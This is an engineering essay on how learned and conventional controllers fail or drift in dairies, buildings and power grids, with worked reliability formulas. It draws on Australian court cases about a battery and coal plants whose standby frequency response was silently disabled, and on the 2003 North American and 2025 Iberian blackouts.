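Repairing a sensor can make a learned controller worse. Suppose the dairy's thermometer reads 2 °C too high while engineers train a model to choose the setpoint. The model learns to set 74 °C, because milk at a displayed 74 °C is really at 72 °C and properly pasteurised. If a technician then recalibrates the thermometer, the model will still set 74 °C and overheat the milk. A supplier can cause the same kind of error by changing the units or averaging period of a data feed. Sensors can also drift on their own, as happened in a trial of learned cooling control in commercial buildings.

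In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) measured how faulty readings affect a learned agent that relieves overloaded lines on a simulated 14-node grid. Their software corrupted only the readings the agent received, not the grid itself. One fault in five replaced a reading with zero, and the rest multiplied it by a random factor. Faults lasted half an hour on average. The team averaged results over 35 runs of up to four simulated weeks.

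The agent's total reward and the time before the grid failed stayed above 90 per cent of normal, except when a new fault began at every five-minute step. But the agent earned much less reward per action, because it intervened more often to get a similar result. As in the cooling and aircraft examples, the problem was easier to see in how much the controller had to do than in the outcome. Recalibration could be more harmful than these faults, because its effect lasts and pushes every decision in the same direction.

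A change in the goal is different because it may not appear in any reading. A factory may tighten its product specification, or a new tariff may make electricity expensive in the evening. The controller will keep optimizing for the old goal, perhaps very well, and its usual score will stay high because the score also measures the old goal. Retraining on fresh data doesn't help unless someone also rewrites the reward.

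### How a controller changes its own data

A controller's commands change the plant, and therefore the data the controller receives next, whereas a demand forecaster can't change the weather it receives as an input. Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, divides the resulting problems into three errors.

*Identification error* arises while engineers collect training data. They usually can't leave an important plant uncontrolled, so the baseline controller stays on and reacts to unmeasured disturbances. In the dairy's records, the steam valve opens furthest when the milk arrives coldest, while the outlet stays at 72 °C. A simple model fitted to the valve and outlet readings would show no effect of steam on temperature. More generally, the network learns a mixture of the plant's behaviour and the disturbances that the baseline controller was correcting.

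*Action error* arises when engineers put the trained network to work with its parameters frozen. Its mistakes push the plant away from the path it would follow under ideal parameters. At each time step, part of the existing deviation remains and the network's mistake adds a little more:

next deviation = Φ × (present deviation) + Λθ̃

Once the deviation has settled, the next one equals the present one. Solving for it gives Lippi's formula for the steady-state shift:

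Δx ≈ (I − Φ)⁻¹Λθ̃

- Δx is the lasting shift in the plant's state, such as its temperatures or positions.
- θ̃ is the parameter error: the frozen network's parameters minus the ideal ones for the task.
- Λ is how far a small change in the parameters moves the plant in one step, by changing the command.
- Φ is how much of a deviation remains after one step with the control loop running.
- I is the identity matrix, which does the job of the number 1 when the other quantities are matrices. The exponent −1 means the matrix inverse, which corresponds to dividing.

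With a single state, these become ordinary numbers. If the network's mistake adds 0.1 degrees per step and half of any deviation remains after each step (Φ = 0.5), the shift settles at 0.1/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2 degrees. If the loop corrects more slowly, so that 90 per cent remains, the same mistake produces a shift of 1 degree.

The formula assumes that the loop is stable, so deviations die away if no new errors occur, and that the shift is small enough for the plant to respond roughly in proportion. A parameter error that never changes the command causes no shift. Near the best operating point, the performance loss grows with the square of the shift, so a small shift does little harm and is easy to overlook.

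*Tracking error* arises if engineers let the network keep learning. As the plant changes, so do the ideal parameters, and the network's parameters lag behind them. Faster learning shortens the lag, but a network that learns too fast reacts to passing disturbances and can shake the plant. Lippi therefore recommends changing the parameters much more slowly than the plant responds.

### Lippi's oscillator simulation

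Lippi tested these ideas on one simulated system, an oscillator that stands in for the joint of a wearable robot. Its angle x, in radians, changes at each step according to

next x = 1.05x + 0.15x³ + command + noise

The factor of 1.05 makes the joint drift away from zero if nothing controls it. The cubic term is strong only at large angles, and at 0.3 radians it is about 1 per cent as large as the linear term. A conventional baseline controller first made the joint follow a wave of 0.3 radians for 150 steps, and Lippi trained a small network on the resulting data, which contained almost no sign of the cubic term. The joint then had to follow a much larger wave, with the frozen network adding a correction to the baseline controller's command.

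In 64 of 100 runs, which differed only in their random noise, the frozen network's joint went out of control. Lippi reports average errors for the other 36:

| Controller | Mean squared tracking error |
|---|---|
| Baseline alone | 0.2037 |
| Baseline with frozen network | 0.1218 |
| Baseline with network that keeps learning | 0.0044 |
| Learning too slowly | 0.7096 |
| Learning too fast, without a limit on each update | 19.3110 |

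Among those 36 runs the frozen network did better than the baseline alone, so anyone who saw only the averages would have thought it an improvement. Its error on the training data was only 0.0001, which also showed no sign of a problem. The equation suggests why noise could determine a run's outcome. With the target at zero, the proportional part of the baseline controller can pull the joint back only from within about 1.9 radians, because beyond that the cubic term outweighs it.

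Together, these results support continued learning less clearly than the 0.0044 does alone. Both badly tuned versions did worse than the frozen network in the runs that counted. A conventional adaptive controller, which adjusts a simpler formula and is mathematically guaranteed to be stable, scored 0.0062, almost as well as the best network.

The simulation also doesn't isolate action error. Lippi changed the task from a small wave to a large one, which would have taken the joint into unfamiliar angles whichever controller was running. A cleaner test would have kept the same wave and changed only the controller. Unlike this joint, many cooling and heating plants settle when left alone, so the 64 per cent failure rate is not an estimate of how often a frozen controller would fail in a building. Lippi names tests on physical hardware as the next step.

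### Why a steady plant teaches a model so little

An out-of-date controller can be retrained on recent data, but the better the plant has been running, the less information those data contain.

In the loop algebra's equation, y = Pu + d, P is the plant's response, u is the command and d is the disturbance. If the output has stayed at zero with a constant command of −10, the record exactly fits both a healthy plant with P = 1 and a disturbance of 10, and a damaged plant with P = 0.5 and a disturbance of 5. Even millions of identical readings over a year can't distinguish between the two.

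A small experiment can distinguish the healthy plant from the damaged one. If the operator raises the setpoint by 1 degree and the disturbance stays the same, the command must rise by 1 unit in the healthy plant and by 2 in the damaged one. Control engineers say that data have *persistent excitation* when the inputs keep varying in enough different ways to determine all the model's parameters. A model with more parameters needs more kinds of variation.

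Natural variation helps only partly, because when weather changes the command, the command is responding to the disturbance, which causes identification error. Lippi calls the conflict between keeping a plant steady and learning about it the "identifiability trap". Operators can escape it by making small, deliberate changes that are independent of the disturbances, though these somewhat reduce comfort or product quality. In a plant with narrow tolerances, the permitted changes may be too small to distinguish from noise. Uninformative data was also a problem in the commercial cooling trial with drifting sensors.

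### Frozen, retrained and continuously adapting controllers

Engineers can freeze a controller's parameters, retrain it at intervals or let it learn continuously. *A Relearning Approach to Reinforcement Learning for control of Smart Buildings* (Naug, Quiñones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2020) compares the first two for a three-storey university building. The controller set the temperature of the air leaving the central unit, and smaller units then heated or cooled that air for each zone. The researchers kept one version frozen and retrained the other each week on a moving three-month window of data.

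Over 31 weeks, the frozen version used 12.8 per cent less cooling energy than the building's old rules, and the retrained version used 12.6 per cent less. For heating, the retrained version used 7.2 per cent less energy than the old rules, while the frozen one used 54.9 per cent more. The frozen version had learned in warm weather and kept supplying cool air in the cold, so the zone units had to use energy to warm the rooms again. A manager who judged the frozen version on the summer's cooling bills would have had no reason to replace it.

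The team ran the comparison in its own model of the building, fitted to data, so the exact percentages may not hold in the real building. The frozen controller was also a weak baseline, since one trained on a full year, including a winter, would probably have done better.

Even with weekly retraining, the controller could perform badly until its next update. When the weather turned cold on 12 October, both versions performed badly, and the retrained one recovered only after its update on the 13th. If the cold had arrived just after an update, the poor performance could have lasted most of a week. Naug and colleagues say their approach works only when conditions change slowly compared with the time between updates. They also assume that the balance between energy and comfort stays fixed.

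A controller that adapts continuously has a shorter gap, as in the French lockdown, but it is harder to approve. Engineers can test a frozen controller once and know it will be the same next month. They can also test a retrained controller before each release, an advantage that Naug and colleagues stress for safety-critical plants. A controller that learns continuously may behave differently within days of passing a test. Lippi also warns that a network learning from one reading at a time fits current conditions and forgets others. For example, a cooling controller that adapted all summer might no longer respond correctly to frost.

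Periodic retraining, with a test before each release, looks like the best default for most plants. Frozen parameters suit plants whose full range of conditions is already in the training data. Continuous adaptation makes sense where conditions change faster than staff can retrain the controller, as long as engineers limit how far and how fast the parameters can change.

### When retraining absorbs a fault

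Retraining can hide equipment faults, a drawback that none of these energy figures include. Naug and colleagues list stuck valves and failed pumps, along with changes in weather and occupancy, as reasons why a controller goes out of date. That is reasonable for control, since the controller has to work with the equipment as it is. But if a model is retrained on data from a plant with a stuck valve, the stuck valve becomes part of its normal baseline, and any alarm that compares the plant with that model will stop flagging the fault.

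The fouled heat exchanger from the earlier example loses 2 per cent of its remaining effectiveness each month. Measured against a reference recorded when the exchanger was clean, the loss passes Kelly and Bushby's 15 per cent threshold in about month 8. If engineers instead refit the reference every month to the latest three months of data, even the oldest data in the window come from an exchanger only about 6 per cent better than the present one. The alarm therefore never sounds, although the exchanger has lost half its effectiveness by month 34.

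Engineers can therefore retrain the controller as often as they like, provided they keep a frozen model of the healthy plant as a reference and continue to compare the plant with it. Grid forecasters at ISO New England (2020) did something similar when they took models trained only on pre-pandemic data, gave them the actual weather, and compared the results with real demand. The models no longer forecast demand well, but because they still reflected pre-pandemic behavior, their errors were a good measure of how far demand had moved.

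Retraining can also provide evidence of what has changed. When Obst and colleagues refitted the French model, the influence of the previous day's demand dropped for working days, especially Mondays, and rose for Saturdays. A neural network's parameters are much harder to interpret, but engineers can give the old and new versions the same recorded conditions and compare their commands. If the new version opens a valve 20 per cent further in the same weather, someone should inspect the equipment before approving the update, whether the retraining was scheduled or prompted by a statistical drift detector.

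## Standby functions that fail before they are needed

Engineers can compare a controller's commands with those a healthy plant would need, but a standby function issues no commands until an emergency. If it breaks before then, the result is a *dormant failure*, a fault that has no effect until the function is needed.

A dormant failure can last a long time. Suppose a plant needs a function on the same date every year, and the function breaks at a random moment. On average, it will have been broken for six months when the date arrives. If emergencies instead come at random, about once a year, the average is a year, because the time to the next emergency doesn't depend on when the last one happened.

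### The Hornsdale battery

The grid in eastern Australia runs at 50 Hz. When a large power station disconnects suddenly, or *trips*, demand exceeds generation and the frequency falls. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) therefore pays generators and batteries to stand by and change their output automatically if the frequency leaves a band of 49.85 to 50.15 Hz. The Hornsdale Power Reserve, a 100 MW battery in South Australia, was one supplier in 2019. The Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Australian Energy Regulator v Hornsdale Power Reserve Pty Ltd* (2022) describes what happened there.

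The strength of a unit's response depends on a setting called *droop*. This is how far the frequency must move, as a percentage of 50 Hz, for the unit to change its output by its full rated power, so a smaller droop means a stronger response. Hornsdale had agreed a droop of 1.7 per cent with AEMO. The court's figures fit a simple formula:

response in MW = 100 × (distance from 50 Hz − 0.15) / (droop × 50)

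The formula subtracts 0.15 because the response starts only at the edge of the band. At 49.5 Hz, the battery should have supplied 100 × 0.35/0.85, or 41 MW.

At 10.05 a.m. on 23 July 2019, Tesla, which helped to operate and maintain the battery, updated the battery's firmware. The update changed the droop to 3.7 per cent. The first three rows of the table below follow from the formula. The other rows give the capacities that the battery could offer in AEMO's markets, which buy separate services for the first six seconds, the first minute and the first five minutes.

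| | Droop 1.7% | Droop 3.7% |
|---|---|---|
| Response at 49.80 Hz | 5.9 MW | 2.7 MW |
| Response at 49.50 Hz | 41 MW | 19 MW |
| Frequency at which the response reaches 100 MW | 49.0 Hz | 48.0 Hz |
| Fast reserve (6 seconds) | 63 MW | 29 MW |
| Slow reserve (60 seconds) | 19 MW | 9 MW |
| Delayed reserve (5 minutes) | 41 MW | 19 MW |

The owner didn't notice. AEMO pays suppliers for standing by, whether or not they have to respond, so the income continued. On 9 October, 78 days after the update, the Kogan Creek power station in Queensland tripped. The battery could deliver at most 46 per cent of the promised response, but this still helped bring the frequency back into the band. AEMO found the shortfall when it analysed the event, and told the owner on 12 November, 34 days after the trip. Tesla corrected the setting two days later.

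By then, Hornsdale had breached 185,738 dispatch instructions. The number is so large because AEMO issues an instruction for each service every five minutes, and Hornsdale sold six services (the three in the table, each for raising and for lowering the frequency). Over 114 days, that comes to about 197,000 instructions, almost exactly the number Hornsdale received. The number of breaches therefore reflects how long the battery was unready, not how often the grid needed it.

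The court ordered a penalty of A$900,000, and the owner had already repaid A$3.4 million of the A$6.4 million it had earned from these services during the period. The breaches caused no actual loss or damage. But in a worse event, the battery would have reached its promised 41 MW only once the grid frequency had fallen to 49.09 Hz, just above the 49 Hz at which customers are likely to lose power.

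Hornsdale had a compliance programme that called for analysing the battery's response after significant events. The programme didn't require a test after a firmware update, because nobody had identified updates as a risk to the frequency settings. The owner's systems also didn't detect the poor response on 9 October.

### Loy Yang A and Bayswater

Two coal-fired power stations owned by AGL, an Australian energy company, were called on many times to provide a standby function while the setting it depended on was off, and the traders who sold the service didn't know it was off. The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Energy Regulator v AGL Loy Yang Marketing Pty Ltd* (2023) describes the setting, called "frequency influence", which made each unit's control system adjust output when the grid's frequency changed.

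At Loy Yang A, operators turned this setting off on two units at various times between December 2019 and May 2020. They had good reasons, including a boiler leak and an erratic speed signal, but didn't tell AGL's traders, who kept selling the standby service to AEMO. With the setting off, the units could not provide the service, and they missed 26 significant disturbances. AGL noticed that one unit had responded incorrectly on 28 January 2020, but investigated and decided no further action was necessary. The units' other faults helped obscure the cause. AEMO identified the problem from recordings of two other January disturbances and notified AGL in early June.

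At Bayswater, the fault lasted almost two years. A new digital control system had introduced an on/off switch for a function that had always been on. Engineers switched the function on and tested it successfully, but the first unit returned to service in September 2018 with the switch off, and a second unit did the same in December 2019. Over the whole period there were 261 significant frequency deviations, about one every three days.

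Bayswater's units also had mechanical governors, which adjust the steam supply as the turbine's speed changes and which nobody could turn off. These provided an initial response that faded over several minutes as the control system returned each unit to its old setpoint. This partial response helped hide the fault, which affected only the five-minute service for raising the frequency. AGL found the fault on 31 July 2020, when it checked its other power stations after AEMO's warning about Loy Yang. Within three weeks, staff accidentally left the switch off again after a test, and they didn't correct it until 25 August.

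The penalties for the two stations totalled A$6 million. The court accepted that AGL could have detected the problem much sooner if it had checked how the units responded to disturbances. The Australian Energy Regulator (AER), which brought both cases, says another generator, CS Energy, paid A$200,000 in 2021 over an alleged failure to ensure it could provide the same kind of service.

### What carries over to learned controllers

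None of these was a learned controller, but two of the causes apply directly to learned controllers. Like a firmware update, a retrained model may behave normally day to day and still have lost its response to a rare event, so engineers who compare the old and new versions should include emergencies. The gap between AGL's operators and traders also matters for learned schedulers. However good its own model was, a scheduler that accepted Hornsdale's declared capacity would have planned on 41 MW when only 19 MW existed.

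These faults were simpler than many that could affect a learned controller. In each case a single setting was wrong, and a technician could have compared it with the agreed value. A neural network has no droop setting to check, because its response to a falling frequency depends on many parameters together. Retraining may change all of them, so an alarm that reports any changed parameter would sound at every update without showing whether the emergency response still worked.

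### The probability of failure on demand

To decide how often to test a standby function, engineers estimate its *average probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it will not work in an emergency. Suppose the function fails at a constant rate of λ times a year, a test every τ years reveals any failure, and repairs are quick. The probability that the function has failed by time t after a test is 1 − e^(−λt), or about λt when λt is small.

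This probability rises in a straight line from zero just after one test to λτ just before the next. An emergency may come at any moment in between, so the relevant figure is the average height of the line:

average probability = (1/τ) × ∫₀^τ λt dt = λτ/2

With λ = 0.02 a year, or one failure in 50 years of service, and a test every year, the result is 0.01, which means the function would already have failed in about one emergency in 100.

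Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses the same formula in its *Partial Proof Testing Example*. The formula applies only to functions that a plant needs at most once a year and at most twice as often as staff test them. HSE also advises that emergencies should be much rarer than tests, because otherwise a failure is likely to go undetected until an emergency.

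The steady failure rate fits wear and corrosion better than it fits the faults at Hornsdale and Bayswater, which began with a change to the control system. For such faults, when operators test matters more than how often. With annual tests, Hornsdale's battery could have stayed at less than half strength for up to a year, while a test on the afternoon of 23 July would have found the fault within hours.

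### What a partial test leaves out

A scheduled test that makes a standby function act, to find out whether it still can, is called a *proof test*. Few proof tests reveal every possible failure. If a test can reveal a share c of failures, known as its *coverage*, the rest stay hidden until a complete overhaul or replacement after T years. The two groups of failures add up to

average probability = cλτ/2 + (1 − c)λT/2

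With λ = 0.02 a year, an annual test, a coverage of 0.6 and an overhaul every ten years, the failures that the test can detect contribute 0.6 × 0.02 × 1/2 = 0.006. Those it can't detect contribute 0.4 × 0.02 × 10/2 = 0.040. The total of 0.046 is more than four times the figure for a perfect test, and most of it comes from the failures the test can't detect.

| Routine test | Coverage | From tested failures | From untested failures | Total |
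|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 100% | 0.010 | 0 | 0.010 |
| Yearly | 60% | 0.006 | 0.040 | 0.046 |
| Monthly | 60% | 0.0005 | 0.040 | 0.0405 |
| Yearly | 90% | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.019 |

Raising the coverage to 90 per cent reduces the total by more than half, while testing twelve times as often reduces it by only about an eighth.

HSE gives a similar example of a valve that must close in an emergency. The valve has 0.016 dangerous failures a year, and the plant can test it fully only during a shutdown every four years, so the average probability that it fails when needed is 0.032. Operators can also do a *partial stroke test*, which moves the valve a short distance without stopping production. This shows whether the valve is stuck, but not whether it closes completely. Doing it every three months lowers the probability to 0.015, of which 0.014 comes from failures that the partial test can't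 reveal. Even hourly partial tests would not get the probability below 0.014. Most of that 0.014 comes from a category labelled "other unknown failures", though HSE's failure rates are only illustrative.

Even a test that closes the valve all the way may not find every fault. Valve Magazine (2017) gives a typical effectiveness of about 70 per cent for a test that only confirms full movement, and less if the valve has to seal tightly.

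According to Rausand and Lundteigen in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, a perfect test would take place under the same conditions as a real emergency and reveal every hidden failure without introducing new ones. Repairs would then leave the equipment as good as new. They call these assumptions unrealistic, but sometimes realistic enough. At Bayswater, the test introduced a new failure because staff left the switch off when they finished.

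### Proof tests in factories

The main international standards for automatic safety systems in process plants are IEC 61508 and IEC 61511. Under IEC 61511, a plant's owner must calculate a safety system's average probability of failure on demand and show that it is low enough for the hazard. The calculation depends on an assumed test interval and coverage, so an owner who skips tests, or tests less thoroughly than assumed, no longer has the calculated protection.

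Inspectors sometimes find that tests fall short in this way, and HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* gives several reasons. Testing a canister of explosion-suppressing powder would destroy it. Staff can't test some components in the usual way while the process is running, and testing others would expose workers to high pressure or toxic material. Some failure modes can't be tested directly. In other cases the method is inadequate, for example when it doesn't check each of a system's duplicate channels.

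The dairy's diversion valve has the same problem. An engineer could send the controller a false reading of 65 °C and watch the valve move. This would test the controller, the wiring and the valve, but not the thermometer. If the thermometer reads 2 °C too high, the valve will pass every such test and still let underheated milk through.

### Hidden failures in protection relays

Power grids depend on thousands of standby devices called *protection relays*. A relay measures the current and voltage on a line or transformer and, when it detects a fault such as a short circuit, signals a circuit breaker to disconnect the equipment. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the maintenance rules for the main transmission grid. NERC's *PRC-005-7 Supplementary Reference and FAQ* (2023) repeats an old description of relays as "silent sentinels", because their performance generally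 isn't visible until a fault occurs.

A relay with a hidden failure may leave a faulty line connected, so that other relays have to disconnect a larger area, or it may disconnect a healthy line. NERC counts both as misoperations and warns that they can cause widespread disturbances. Both are likely to happen when the fault that exposes the relay has already weakened the grid.

NERC's *Standard PRC-005-6* required owners to check equipment at least once every six calendar years for an ordinary relay, every twelve for a digital relay that diagnoses itself and raises an alarm, and every four months for an unmonitored communication link between relays.

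The formula shows why it can be reasonable to inspect the more sophisticated relay less often. At the illustrative rate of λ = 0.02 a year, an ordinary relay with a perfect test every six years has an average probability of failure of 0.06. If self-diagnosis catches 90 per cent of the more sophisticated relay's failures immediately, only the remaining 10 per cent wait for the twelve-year test, and the average probability is 0.1 × 0.02 × 12/2 = 0.012.

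A relay can be in perfect electrical condition and still have the wrong settings, so the standard required staff to verify the settings of both types as well. The most closely monitored relays also had to raise an alarm if a setting changed. Such an alarm could have revealed Hornsdale's altered droop on the day of the update.

### Small disturbances as free tests

Grid frequency sometimes leaves its normal band without a serious emergency. Each time, a standby unit has to respond a little, and its owner can compare that response with the correct one. At Hornsdale, the battery should have produced 5.9 MW in a dip to 49.80 Hz, but the altered battery would have produced 2.7 MW. Because the droop is a fixed slope, the response would have been 46 per cent of the correct value in both small and large dips.

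After the incident, the owner adopted this approach and now checks the battery's response after every significant event. If there hasn't been one, it checks at least once a week how the battery responded to any smaller deviation in the previous seven days. In the formula, replacing an annual test with a weekly one divides the contribution of the failures covered by the test by 52.

The τ in the formula is the time between tests whose results somebody evaluates. Bayswater had a natural test about every three days, but AGL didn't check the responses properly, so the tests didn't shorten the time the failure stayed dormant. The AER's *Contingency Frequency Control Ancillary Services (FCAS) Compliance Bulletin* (2022) therefore asks suppliers to assess their actual response whenever the frequency leaves the normal band. AEMO provides a spreadsheet for the calculation. The AER also recommends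 automatic alerts to operators and traders when a setting changes.

Rules for power stations now include similar checks. In July 2026 the Reliability Panel of the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which makes the electricity market's rules, published new guidelines, the *Template for Compliance Programs* (2026). Owners must promptly assess any firmware change that is likely to affect a plant's performance. One recommended way to check frequency control is to record every major disturbance at high speed and compare the plant's response with a model or with its past performance. The panel specifies that monitoring means this kind of quantitative comparison and "not just mere logging". Another recommended check is to test the governor every four years and after any relevant change.

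Natural disturbances are only partial tests. A dip to 49.80 Hz shows whether the battery's droop is correct, but not whether the battery can deliver 100 MW or sustain its output for five minutes. The panel therefore suggests that plants with continuous monitoring focus their deliberate tests on severe conditions that normal operation may never produce.

Everyday use can also test one part of a standby system without testing another. When the frequency falls too far, grids use ordinary circuit breakers on local lines to disconnect some customers as a last resort. NERC's experts thought these breakers probably operate often enough in local faults to satisfy any test schedule. But opening a breaker because of a fallen branch does not test the relay that detects a falling frequency.

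According to the AER, when natural disturbances are too rare, engineers can feed a simulated frequency signal into plants whose control systems measure frequency electronically, then record the response. This doesn't work for mechanical governors, so their owners often rely on natural disturbances.

### Testing a learned emergency controller

Suppose a grid operator trained a network to decide, within a second of a large power station tripping, how much battery power to release and which customers to disconnect. Rausand and Lundteigen's requirement that test conditions match the real emergency would be very hard to meet. Each closure of a shutdown valve is fairly similar, but the network might respond correctly to the loss of one power station and wrongly to the loss of another. Its success would depend on which lines were already out, how much charge the batteries had and which sensors were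 still sending data.

A failure rate per year poorly describes a standby AI controller. A network with frozen parameters doesn't wear out, and if it has no random element, it always gives the same command for the same inputs. Repeating the same test every year could reveal a dead communication link or the wrong software version, but not a scenario in which the network had always made the wrong choice. The network could also become less reliable with no change to its software. For example, Dogoulis and colleagues' grid models became far less accurate when a single line was disconnected.

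A more useful measure is q, the share of emergencies that the controller handles wrongly. If engineers draw n emergencies at random from those the grid might face and the controller handles all of them correctly, they can be 95 per cent confident that q is below about 3/n, because a controller with q = 3/n would have only about a 5 per cent chance of passing every test. To show with the same confidence that q is below 0.01, engineers would need the controller to pass about 300 tests without a failure.

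No operator would trip 300 power stations for a test, so engineers would have to simulate most of the scenarios, and the result would apply only to emergencies like the simulated ones. Suppose 5 per cent of real emergencies are unlike anything in the simulator, and the controller fails in half of these. Even if it fails in only 1 per cent of the others, its overall failure probability is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.5, or about 0.035. Most of this comes from the unfamiliar emergencies, and simulating more of the familiar ones wouldn't reduce that part. Engineers would have to add new kinds of scenario, just as a better valve test has to cover new kinds of failure.

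Simulation also can't confirm that the installed equipment will carry out the network's commands. The AEMC Reliability Panel thinks this is true even of *hardware-in-the-loop* testing, which connects a simulated grid to a real controller or a close copy of it. The panel considers such tests a useful supplement, but also wants owners to monitor and test the actual plant from end to end. For a learned emergency controller, engineers could feed a simulated disturbance into the installed sensors' inputs and check that the batteries and breakers respond. They would also need to rerun the full set of scenarios after every retraining or major change to the grid.

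Small natural disturbances would provide less evidence about a learned controller than they do about the battery at Hornsdale. With a fixed droop, a correct response at 49.80 Hz is good evidence about the response at 49.00 Hz, at least until the battery reaches its maximum output. A neural network can respond correctly to small dips in frequency and incorrectly to a large one. This is a strong reason to keep a simple rule such as droop for the immediate response to rare emergencies, and to use learned models where everyday operation tests them. To justify replacing the rule, a learned controller would have to do much better in simulated emergencies, because its owner would have much less evidence about how it would behave in a real one.

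## Incidents in power grids and industrial plants

The dormant faults at Hornsdale and at AGL's power stations led to fines but no blackout. Several well-documented accidents in the power and process industries also began with people relying on automatic equipment that was not doing what they thought. All of that equipment was conventional, so the accidents cannot be used to estimate how often learned controllers fail, but they show how long a fault can stay hidden and which checks would have exposed it.

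### The North American blackout of 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout that began in Ohio cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Transmission lines owned by the utility FirstEnergy had sagged into overgrown trees and disconnected one after another. Two computer programs should have warned grid operators, but neither was working properly.

The first was FirstEnergy's alarm program. A control room receives far more measurements than anyone can watch, so the program compared them with their limits and alerted the operators when a line disconnected or a voltage went out of range. It stopped at about 14:14. According to BTW Media, which summarises the official timeline, FirstEnergy lost its first major line to a tree 51 minutes later, at 15:05:41. The operators' screens still displayed data, and a lack of alarms is also normal when nothing is wrong.

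At 14:32 a neighbouring utility phoned about a line that had briefly disconnected, but FirstEnergy's operators had received no alarm about it. Technicians found that the computers running the alarms had failed, and at 15:08 they restarted one. The alarms still did not work, but the technicians did not ask the operators about them. The operators recognised the alarm failure at about 15:42, after outside callers told them about problems with lines that their own system had not reported. By then three major lines were out. A fourth failed just before 16:06, and the collapse spread across the region within minutes.

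The second program was a *state estimator* belonging to the regional coordinator now called MISO. A grid's sensor readings are incomplete and sometimes contradict each other, so a state estimator calculates the voltages and power flows that best fit them. Another program then uses the result to check whether the grid could survive the loss of one more line. MISO's estimator normally ran every five minutes. Soon after noon it produced bad results because it had the wrong status for one line. An analyst turned off the automatic runs, corrected the error and forgot to turn them on again. The Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout* quotes investigators as saying that the analyst went to lunch thinking the system had been restored.

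MISO's staff noticed at about 14:40, roughly an hour and a half later. A second wrong line status then prevented a good solution until about 16:04, when it was too late to be useful.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout* lists organisational failings among the causes. FirstEnergy had no procedures to keep operators aware of whether their critical monitoring tools worked, and it did not routinely use an effective program for checking what the next line failure would do. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) goes further and rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause, because the responsibility lay with organisations and their decisions. The failed alarms still delayed the operators. Investigators estimated that disconnecting at least 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line failed might have prevented the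 wider blackout.

Simple checks would have exposed both software failures. Engineers can send a harmless test alarm through the alarm system every few minutes and have a separate device sound a warning if it doesn't arrive. For the state estimator, a display of the time since the last good solution would have been enough. Learned forecasters need similar checks because a forecast that has stopped updating may still look reasonable for hours.

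### The Iberian blackout of 2025

High voltage caused a blackout across mainland Spain and Portugal at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. A panel of 49 European experts called it the first blackout of its kind on the continent. The panel published its final report in March 2026.

Voltage on an alternating-current grid depends on *reactive power*, energy that flows back and forth between the grid and equipment such as coils and capacitors without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage, and producing it raises the voltage. Bialek (2026) explains in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* that reactive power can't travel far, so plants near a voltage problem have to correct it. Transmission lines produce more reactive power than they absorb when they carry little current, so voltage tends to rise when power flows fall.

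Spain controlled its voltage in three main ways:

- Conventional power stations had automatic regulators that were supposed to absorb more reactive power as the voltage rose.
- Wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was.
- Operators connected large coils, called *shunt reactors*, by hand.

Only the power stations' regulators controlled voltage automatically, and they did less than the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had requested. *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation by ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators, shows that the rules required plants to match a reference value at least 75 per cent of the time. Some plants fell short and faced no financial penalty.

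Accounts of the shortfall differ. POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* also describes the 75 per cent as a share of time, but Bialek and pv magazine describe plants that delivered less than 75 per cent of the amount requested. The share of time is the weaker requirement. If inspectors measured it over an hour, a plant could miss its reference for 15 minutes and still comply, even though the final voltage rise took less than 90 seconds.

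The trouble started when power and voltage oscillated during two periods in the half hour before the blackout. Operators damped the oscillations by reconnecting lines and reducing exports. Both measures left the average line carrying less power, so the voltage rose but stayed within limits. Operators had also disconnected some reactors when the voltage dipped during the oscillations. At 12:32 only about 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest.

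| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large wind and solar plants reduced output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnected, taking 355 MW with it |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnected, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Plants in several provinces disconnected, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
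| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnected |

Each loss of generation raised the voltage because the lost plant was no longer absorbing reactive power and the lines were carrying less power. The higher voltage then caused more plants to disconnect.

Some plants disconnected too early. Bialek points out that Spain's transmission voltages stayed below the permitted maximum of 435 kV until 12:33:18, by which time more than 2,000 MW of generation had disconnected. The panel found that engineers had set some overvoltage protection below the required limits, and that some devices acted instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. Such faults can stay hidden until the voltage rises unusually high, and then the same fault can appear at many plants within a few seconds.

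The grid's last defence was an automatic scheme that disconnects customers when frequency falls. POWER Magazine reports that the scheme worked as its designers intended but could not stop the collapse, because they had planned for a shortage of generation. Disconnecting customers reduced the flow on the lines, which raised the voltage further. Bialek adds that blocking the scheme would not have prevented the blackout. A proof test of this standby function would have found no fault.

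### What monitoring could have changed in Spain

According to pv magazine, Red Eléctrica's operators could not see in real time the gap between the reactive power the grid required and the amount generators supplied. They could see the voltage, which was within limits at 12:32. Similarly, in the earlier air-conditioning example, the room stayed at its setpoint while the valve ran out of travel. For voltage, headroom is the extra reactive power that plants and reactors can still absorb. The panel's simulations indicate that more headroom could have prevented the cascade.

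The panel recommended making this margin visible in real time and switching reactors automatically. It also wants grid operators to investigate every time a generator disconnects unexpectedly in normal operation. This would let them use small disturbances to test protection settings, as Hornsdale's owner now uses small frequency deviations to test its battery.

The investigators faced the same lack of data as the operators. Several plant owners said they had no fault records for disconnections before the blackout, and distribution companies had no production data for generators below 1 MW, which are mostly rooftop solar panels. The panel could not establish why some plants disconnected.

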